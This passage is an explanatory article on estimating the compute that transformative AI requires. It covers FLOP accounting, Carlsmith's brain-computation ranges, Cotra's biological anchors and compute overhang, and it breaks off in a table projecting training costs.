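# How much compute transformative AI needs, and how to test claims that there is already enough

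## What does it mean to have enough computing power for transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers have tried for decades to estimate how much computing power it would take. Early forecasters, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, asked when affordable computers would match the human brain. Later work asks how much computing power is needed to train a suitable system by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself over very many examples instead of following rules written by people. The answers differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), partly because of ignorance about brains and algorithms and partly because people use the word "enough" to mean several different things.

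### Units, and one worked example

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, such as the total used in a finished training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or, by analogy, a brain. People in the field use "compute" loosely to mean either.

Language models are a convenient example because their arithmetic is regular. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores what it has learned in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training requires more, because after processing a token in a forward pass, the computer must work backwards through the network to find how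 each parameter should change. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimates that this backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still starts from the same two operations per parameter.

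Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and then only the "active" parameters count. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and its main training run covered 33 trillion tokens. So:

- one generated token costs 2 × 49 billion, or about 10¹¹ FLOP;
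- the training run cost 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP.

A chip working steadily at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 300 years to complete that run, and ten thousand such chips would take about eleven days. Real workloads achieve only a fraction of a chip's peak speed, called the utilization. At 40% utilization, the ten thousand chips would take about four weeks.

These figures are rough and probably low. Kaplan and colleagues dropped a term that grows with the length of the text a model processes at once, which was reasonable when their models processed 1,024 tokens at a time. DeepSeek's model accepts a million, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the part of the computation that relates tokens to one another becomes the main bottleneck at extreme lengths. The calculation also leaves out the training that follows the main run.

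The 10²⁵ FLOP are training compute, the total used to produce a model. The 10¹¹ FLOP per token are inference compute, used to run the model. Neither figure includes experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas, most of which presumably don't work, before the final training run. A laboratory can use the same chips for all three purposes, so using more of them to serve customers leaves fewer for research.

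FLOP also measure only one aspect of a computer's capacity. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) warns that a machine's arithmetic units sit idle if it cannot store the information it needs or move it quickly enough. His estimates assume adequate memory and communication, so he says they cannot be used to determine which actual computers would be sufficient.

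### Transformative or human-level?

The term "transformative AI" became common largely through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the rough definition above and then a more detailed one, which a system can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that brings about the transition. It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Or it could itself be the main driver of the transition, as sufficiently advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. Open Philanthropy later published a separate note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, to stress that it meant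 a much larger change than people usually mean by "transformative technologies".

Human-level AI can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Similar concepts include "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that all these concepts focus on systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. Transformative AI need not be either, because it is defined by its effects on the world.

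The choice between the two can raise or lower the amount of compute needed. Transformative AI may need less. Karnofsky imagines systems that read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as the Industrial Revolution did, while lacking many other human abilities. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he later named this idea PASTA and defined it as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement. Such a system might be smaller because it would not also need to be a competent nurse or novelist.

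But transformative AI may also need more computing power than human-level AI, because a single human-level system would have little effect on the economy. Suppose such a system needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to work at human speed. It would occupy a thousand chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, and at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour it would cost $2,000 an hour. It would be human-level AI, but far too expensive to pass Karnofsky's wage test. If the same abilities needed only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the system would cost $2 an hour, less than most workers in rich countries. So even if existing computers are enough for AGI, they may not be enough to transform the economy.

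### Four meanings of "enough"

A sufficiency claim, that is, a claim that a stated amount of compute is enough for a stated capability, can concern any of the following:

1. Running one system at a useful speed. The measure is FLOP/s, together with memory.
2. Training one system by a method that somebody already knows. The measure is a total in FLOP.
3. Discovering the method. This takes experiment compute, spread over years and over many failures, and it also takes ideas.
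4. Running so many systems that the economy changes. The measure is again FLOP/s, now summed over the whole fleet.

Some people accept one of these and deny the next, as Carlsmith does. He thinks it more likely than not that a computer running the right software at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could match the brain's performance. In 2020, about ten graphics chips costing $10,000 each could run at that speed. Yet he does not conclude that such systems are near, because the software "may be very hard to create" and training a system takes far more computation than using it. He gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Much of the debate about hardware is only about running one system; *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, for instance, argues that the brain's computation is a good upper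 bound on the computation this requires.

There could be enough compute to train a human-level system before anyone knows how to train one. The claim that 10²⁵ FLOP would suffice means that some procedure would turn that much computation into such a system, but researchers may still have to find that procedure. (A child learns within twenty years or so, but with a brain whose design took evolution far longer to find.) Karnofsky points out that a training run also needs researchers, experiments, and perhaps above all some way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task that matters. This is easy when the task is predicting the next word of a text, but it could be prohibitively difficult for original science, where a single try may last months and it may take years more to learn whether it succeeded. Someone who believes this can accept that all the chips needed for the final training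 run are already in use and still expect transformative AI to take a long time.

Even after discovering the method and training one system, a laboratory might have the hardware to run only a few copies. That looks unlikely based on today's models, because training them takes much more computation than running them. If DeepSeek's model took 30 days to train, the same chips could afterwards generate about 38 million tokens per second, counting only their arithmetic speed. That is enough for nearly a million copies writing 40 tokens a second each. Memory limits would reduce the number, perhaps by a lot, and it would fall further if a future system had to work through many tokens before each useful answer. Whether a million copies would change an economy of several billion workers depends on how good they are and what they do.

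The amount of compute needed under the fourth meaning also depends on how AI transforms the world. If it does so through a few decisive inventions, a modest number of AI scientists might be enough, so someone could expect a transformation while denying that there are enough chips to replace the labor force. If it does so by taking over most people's jobs, the number of AI workers must be enormous.

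### Effective compute, and why the year matters

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. If researchers find a training method that reaches the same test score with half the FLOP, their effective compute doubles without any new chips. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes this gain over time: if innovations halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance every year, effective compute doubles every year on the same hardware.

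Any estimate of the compute required therefore applies to a particular date, even if none is given. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, makes the date explicit. According to a guide to her work by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, she first asks how much compute a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms, and only then allows for better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets.

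An estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI depends heavily on which year's algorithms it assumes. If the requirement were 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, for example, Cotra's assumption that efficiency doubles every two to three years would lower it about fivefold by 2026, to 2 × 10²⁹. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute language models need for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would halve nine times in six years, to 2 × 10²⁷. Someone who quotes "10³⁰ FLOP" in 2026 without specifying 2020 algorithms could therefore be off by a factor of 500. Even the corrected figure is uncertain, because researchers measured these rates on performance that models had already reached, and the rates may not hold for abilities that no model has.

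A year is only shorthand for a set of methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the measured gain depends strongly on the starting point and on the scale of training. It extrapolates a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network, and attributes a factor of 352 to replacing the LSTM with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Measured from the transformer, the gain is less than tenfold. Laboratories also don't all have the same algorithms at the same time. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute.

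*Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short post on terminology, argues that with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough to train human-level AI. That seems right, so the claim that enough hardware already exists, given the right algorithm, has almost no content until the speaker explains how good an algorithm they mean and why anyone should expect to find it.

### Compute overhang, and what depends on the answer

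The same post also objects that researchers use "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" in several incompatible senses. It prefers to use them to mean that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. An older usage, set out in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, is more helpful for thinking about sudden change. In that usage, an overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time anyone develops the software for them. In terms of the four meanings, there are enough chips to run a fleet before anyone has discovered the software.

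Whether there is an overhang affects how abruptly transformative AI might arrive. With an overhang, the first powerful system would probably be followed almost at once by many more, because its owners could run them on existing chips. AI Impacts expects that without one, the first systems would be expensive and therefore rare for a while, which would give people some time to adjust. Some people concerned about the dangers of AI once argued for developing it quickly, so that the most capable systems would always need a large part of the world's hardware and no single breakthrough could release thousands of them. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes this argument and calls acting on it suicidal, because nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe. The dispute matters only if there isn't already an overhang, which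 is a factual question about chips and algorithms.

The date of arrival also depends on whether there is already enough compute. Cotra's method forecasts that date by estimating the first year in which a developer could afford the training compute. If developers could afford enough some time ago, we can infer little about the date from compute, and the forecast has to rest on how fast people find the necessary methods.

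Governments have begun to regulate AI by counting FLOP. Under the European Union's guidelines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model trained on more than 10²³ FLOP counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and is not confined to a specialised task. The ability that a fixed threshold corresponds to changes over time. If the compute needed halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²³ in about four and a half years. Limits on the supply of chips face a similar difficulty, because their effect depends on how much compute transformative AI needs. They could delay it for years if training takes a thousand times more compute than any developer can now assemble. If the chips already in data centers are enough to train the system and run the fleet, a limit on new chips could still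 slow the experiments needed to discover the method, but it would come too late to hold back transformative AI once somebody had that method.

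## How much computation does the human brain perform?

The human brain is the only known system that does everything a human-level AI would have to do, so people usually estimate how much computing power such an AI needs by first estimating how much computation the brain performs. They then use that figure in other estimates, such as how much compute training would take or how many AI workers the world's chips could run. If the brain figure is off by a factor of a thousand, those estimates will be off by the same factor.

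Neurons don't add or multiply floating-point numbers, so strictly speaking the brain has no FLOP to count. Carlsmith instead asks what speed, in FLOP/s, would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week. The computer has to produce outputs as good as a person's from the same inputs, but it doesn't have to be conscious or work the way a brain does.

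Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computation to estimating how many bricks a bridge would need when the only bridge across the river is steel. If we can work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, we know that number is enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. Simulating the brain's molecules would be like copying the steel atom by atom, which is a different and much larger job. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that doing this in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s, some hundred trillion times more than the figures Carlsmith finds most plausible.

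### Counting synapses and spikes

Most estimates start from the brain's wiring. A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. When its voltage passes a threshold, it fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels on to the synapses it forms with further neurons. Each spike that arrives at a synapse nudges the receiving neuron's voltage up or down, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. Carlsmith's "mechanistic method" estimates what it would cost to model these events, and its core is a single multiplication:

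| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The synapse count is roughly 100 billion neurons multiplied by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Neuroscientists have counted the neurons fairly well (about 86 billion), but the number of synapses is less certain.

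The assumed firing rate has changed most since the early estimates. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that rate in 1998 when he arrived at 10¹⁷ operations per second. But the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of just 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and he put the actual average in the cortex at 0.16. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes may tend to pick up the most active cells, a bias that doesn't affect the energy calculation. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted nevertheless used averages of 1 to 10 spikes per second, and a rate of 10 would raise the top of his range to 10¹⁸.

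The number of FLOP to assign to each spike is largely a matter of judgment. If a spike matters only because it changes the receiving neuron's voltage by a certain amount, one addition is enough, and it can be low-precision because synapses seem to have few distinguishable strengths. But the effect of a real spike rises and decays over some milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for that, and Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to cover whatever else the simple model omits.

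A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires, and it might have to do so at every time step, including the many in which the neuron stays silent. The cost depends on the model:

- A simple unit of the kind used in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, needs 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹³ for the brain.
- A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, needs about 10,000 per neuron, or 10¹⁵.
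- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs about a million per neuron, or 10¹⁷.

Carlsmith suspects that most computational neuroscientists with a view on the matter would call the last of these overkill. He allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike for learning and expects the brain's other signals to add little. Many of the chemical messengers that diffuse between cells, for example, act slowly and affect whole groups of neurons at once. At this level of precision, the total stays between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

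Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike and then noticed that a 100-fold margin would cover most of the complications he knew of. The matching ranges for synapses, firing and learning are therefore not independent confirmation.

### Scaling up from the retina

Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. Moravec (1998) chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that first processes an image. He estimated that it detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

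Both the retina estimate and the way Moravec scales it up to the whole brain are open to dispute. In an earlier version, which he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he scaled by the number of neurons instead of by size and got 10¹³. The retina estimate may be much further off. Neuroscientists later trained deep neural networks to predict how individual retinal cells respond to images, and some of these networks use at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. About a million cells carry the retina's output. If each needed its own network, the retina would take 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure, and by the same scaling the brain would take 10¹⁸. That is probably too high, since neighbouring cells could share much of the computation. Still, detecting edges falls far short of reproducing the retina's full output, and it is hard to say how much of the difference matters for seeing.

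The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain, because signals pass through it almost entirely in one direction. Other researchers have used the visual cortex, which processes images at a later stage and can be compared with image-recognition software, but nobody knows everything the visual cortex does. Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight for these reasons, and takes the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't much too low.

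### The energy limit

Physics offers a way to set a ceiling without knowing how neurons work. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so at a minimum of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. (Anders Sandberg, whose 2016 calculation Carlsmith cites, got 1.6 × 10²², but he used an energy per bit less than half the correct value.) If every basic step of the brain's computation discards at least one bit, and a computer can imitate each step with one FLOP, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough.

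Neither assumption is certain. A computation can in principle avoid erasing information, in which case Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the energy it uses. Some physical processes use very little energy but take a great many FLOP to simulate, so a machine that had to simulate such a process step by step might exceed the ceiling. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling.

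The true figure is probably far below this ceiling. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and neurons use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for the information they handle. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives very roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second. This is close to the range from counting spikes, which is suggestive, although bits and FLOP measure different things.

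### Communication

The last of Carlsmith's methods starts from how much information the brain moves. AI Impacts used a benchmark that measures how many links of a large network a computer can follow per second. It estimated that the brain's signals follow between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second. The computers it examined followed about 1.7 billion links for every 10¹² FLOP, so a computer with the brain's communication capacity would typically have between 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

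This method identifies the sort of computer that has the brain's communication capacity, but the brain may balance communication and arithmetic quite differently from a supercomputer. A small flow of information also doesn't imply a small amount of computation. For example, finding the prime factors of one 800-bit number took about 900 years of processor time. Carlsmith didn't vet the method and included it mainly to prompt further work.

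### How confident is Carlsmith?

His central figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of the mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough for the brain's tasks, and puts the probability that they require more than 10²¹ at under 10%. His best-guess median for one type of brain model is also around 10¹⁵.

These are the judgments of a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, and he warns that the selection probably favored people sympathetic to low figures. Scientists also can hardly be sure which details matter in the brain's 86 billion neurons if they can't say which ones matter in the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have had a map of the worm's neural connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. A shortage of computing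 power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

### Might neurons compute far more than this?

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from work that David Beniaguev and colleagues released in 2020. They trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. The network needed seven layers and about 10 million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond. That comes to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 100 billion of them, two million times Carlsmith's central figure. When they removed one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

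Carlsmith replies that a smaller network might do the same job, as Beniaguev and colleagues themselves expected, and that a system can be hard to predict without being able to compute much. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, though a hurricane can't be used as a computer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing how much a neuron can compute by training a single living one to do something that normally requires a network of that size, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the higher figure. Because they fitted their network to a simulation of a neuron, it also had to reproduce any simulated detail that makes no difference to what a brain can do.

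There is also an argument that a neuron's branches can't add much computation. They form a tree, so each branch can combine only the inputs that reach it. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one further operation, which takes 10 FLOP, to the sum. The total is 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own further operation, raises it only to 1,120. But this argument is much weaker if the computer has to recalculate every branch each millisecond while most synapses are silent. Then 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could multiply the total by a similar factor. Carlsmith regards this as probably the largest uncertainty about how much compute it takes to determine when neurons fire, and that seems right.

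### A million dollars an hour

The dispute about neurons greatly affects the estimated cost of a machine that matches the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and the cost of running its equivalent on the chips of the time at about $1 million an hour. They started from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Relying on Beniaguev and colleagues, they multiplied this by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complex than artificial ones. They multiplied it by another 100 or so because they counted a neuron as computing even when it doesn't fire, and assumed it could compute 100 times a second while firing only once.

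They assumed that an Nvidia H100, then the leading AI chip, would deliver about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s and cost $2.50 an hour at scale, roughly half the lowest cloud price they found in May 2023. A brain-equivalent would then need 100,000 to a million H100s, costing $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

Almost all of this comes from the two corrections. Without them, the same chips and prices give $2.50 to $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think human-equivalent AI could transform the economy only if it cost at most $25 an hour. Their assumptions about the chip matter much less, because they put its minimum hourly price at about $1, and even its best-case speed is only four times the speed they used.

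Correcting only for how often neurons compute doesn't overturn Carlsmith's estimate, because it raises his 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, the top of his range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are only partly right that he counts computation only when neurons fire. He does this for synapses, but he counts computation for firing decisions at every time step. The million dollars therefore depends mainly on the correction for complexity, which rests on one study, Beniaguev's. That study predicted data from a simulated neuron, not laboratory data as they say. Their figure is reasonable, and perhaps even low, if Beniaguev's network is a good measure of what a neuron contributes to thought. Otherwise, little else in their argument supports a figure above 10¹⁷.

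### Memory and data movement

Even if Carlsmith's central figure is right, a single H100 could not hold the model he has in mind. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the synapse strengths alone would fill 1,250 to 12,500 H100s. At $2.50 an hour each, these would cost roughly $3,000 to $31,000 an hour, even though one H100 could do the arithmetic. Izhikevich had the same problem with his brain simulation. He lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

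The mechanistic estimate counts no computation for a synapse while no spike is arriving, but the chips commonly used for AI often multiply by zero when there is nothing to compute. If a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would need between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith considers this an engineering challenge, which special hardware might solve.

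The memory problem looks less serious for an AI that doesn't copy the brain's wiring. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has about a sixtieth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, even using the lowest synapse count. Many copies of a model can also share one set of stored parameters, which reduces the memory needed per copy. Sharing would be harder if each copy had to keep learning from its own experience, as people do, because the copies would gradually need different parameters.

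### Is the brain's way of computing a good one?

All of these estimates assume that a computer would do roughly as much work as the brain does, but it could well need to do less. Neurons are noisy, so the brain seems to use many of them to represent a quantity that a digital computer can store as one number. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. Counting parts can also mislead when we don't understand the machine. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, an older Nvidia chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors running at a billion cycles per second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip actually performs about 10¹⁴. A similar mistake about the brain would make even 10¹⁵ FLOP/s far too high, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a lower figure.

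On the other hand, evolution has had a very long time to make the brain efficient, and some operations that a digital chip has to work through step by step may take the brain almost no extra resources, because chemistry or electricity does them directly. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected that at least some tasks use most of the brain's resources and that the brain does them about as efficiently as possible.

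Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think it 80% likely that human-level AI will need computation within four orders of magnitude of their brain figure, or about 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. At the low end, one human-equivalent would need ten H100s, which together cost $25 an hour.

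## How have training requirements been estimated from biology, and how did those forecasts fare?

The brain's speed helps estimate only the compute needed to run a human-level system. Training one takes much more, and biology suggests several rough estimates of how much, which differ widely. Cotra (2020) combined them in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy known in the field as "Bio Anchors". The report concerns a single model that would be transformative if many copies of it were running.

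Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, so Cotra's estimate is a probability distribution. It is a weighted mixture of six hypotheses, called anchors, each of which relates the requirement to a biological quantity. The medians below come from Cotra's report, and the weights come from Epoch AI's guide to it.

| Anchor | What training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
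|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes by age 32, with an allowance for worse algorithms | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from stretches of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with stretches of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with stretches of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
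| Genome | A network as fast as a brain, with as few parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the case where training would take more compute than any anchor suggests. The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends heavily on the weights, which are Cotra's personal judgments. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the report, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

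### One lifetime, and all of evolution

The lifetime anchor starts from Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, so the total is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is only about ten times the compute DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra doubts that a machine could learn with so little. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, learned from 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. Babies may also be born with a head start from evolution, such as a rough grasp of faces and physical objects. She therefore multiplies the estimate by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", and gets 10²⁷.

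She then adjusts her estimates to reflect that nobody had built a transformative model. AlphaStar's training cost about $1 million, and companies would have spent far more if they had expected to get a transformative model. She therefore sets the probability of any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP to about zero. She also lowers the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger requirements. Together, these changes remove about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raise its median to 10²⁸ FLOP. The short-horizon anchor loses about 10%, and the others hardly change.

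The same argument now applies to larger training runs. DeepSeek's V4 run took about 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a rate discussed below, matching it with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than Cotra's unadjusted median for this anchor. No model trained with that much compute has yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's. Some critics nevertheless thought a 5% weight on this anchor was far too low. They argued that researchers who found a learning algorithm like the brain's might need only 10 to 100 simulated lifetimes to get it working, or 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Experience with language models doesn't refute this, because language models learn in a different way.

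For evolution, Cotra multiplies the length of time since the first neurons by the amount of computation going on at any moment. Animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time our ancestors were tiny, so she takes the nematode, a small worm, as typical. She assumes that a nematode performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at once, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The total is

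10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Today's seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would add only about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms. Cotra believes that engineers could improve on evolution, for instance by using smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. But she leaves the median at 10⁴¹, which she admits is a fudge to make up for things she didn't count, such as information processing before true neurons evolved.

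### Networks the size of a brain

The three neural-network anchors have almost two-thirds of the weight, and they rely on biology mainly for one number, the brain's computing speed. Cotra allows for designs somewhat worse than the brain's and assumes that a transformative model would use about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much information as a person does in one second. The existing networks she looked at use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per input, and a model working at human speed might process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. From these figures she estimates about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

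Larger networks need more data. Cotra estimates the number of data points as 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters, so 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters need about 6 × 10¹⁴ data points. The training compute is then

F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8,

where F is the FLOP per subjective second and H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For a model that predicts text, this can be as little as one token. For a model that has to learn how to plan a career, it could be years. With a horizon of one year, or 3 × 10⁷ seconds, the formula gives

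10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁷ × 6 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP,

which is close to Cotra's long-horizon median. A horizon a thousand times shorter cuts the result a thousandfold. (Her short and medium medians are up to twenty times lower than this implies, because she calculates them from distributions over every input.)

Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her case for a long one is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and the standard training method is far less efficient. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while a human professional trains for a few years. She doubts that researchers can design an efficient learning method by hand and thinks they may have to train a model to be a good learner instead. Animals presumably evolved to be good learners in a similar way, and natural selection could only favor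 one brain over another after the animals had lived long enough to reproduce.

On the other hand, people can reward individual steps that are likely to help later. A model might also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or its short-term skills might carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI's Dota program trained with a horizon of only about 2 minutes, yet it learned to beat strong players in matches of about 20 minutes because its excellent short-range tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

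Cotra estimates the cost of training a model that can master an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, to see whether long horizons could explain the slow progress of machines that learn to learn. She assumes a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, and gets 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. (The printed formula uses 10¹¹ for the number of parameters, but her result matches 3 × 10⁹.) That cost is high enough to explain why nobody had trained such a model.

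Cotra uses the same example against the genome anchor. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and evolution searched among genomes, a much smaller space than all possible brains. If researchers could search a similarly small space, they could train a model with only 750 million parameters, though each data point would still take years of experience. But mice have genomes of about the same size as ours, so on this hypothesis the video-game learner should have cost less than $3 million, and nobody had built one despite attempts. She is also sceptical because each parameter in such a network would have to control millions of operations, and engineers don't know how to design one.

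### From FLOP to dates

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and that better algorithms halve the amount of compute needed every 2 to 3 years. She also assumes that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every 2 years until it reaches 1% of the largest national economy. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that Cotra expected the largest run to cost $1 billion in 2025.

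A simplified version shows how these rates turn into dates. It assumes that both halving times are 2.5 years and that the largest economy will be worth about $50 trillion in 2050.

| | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $6 billion | $180 billion | $500 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Physical FLOP | 9 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³² |
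| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 16 | 260 | 4,000 |
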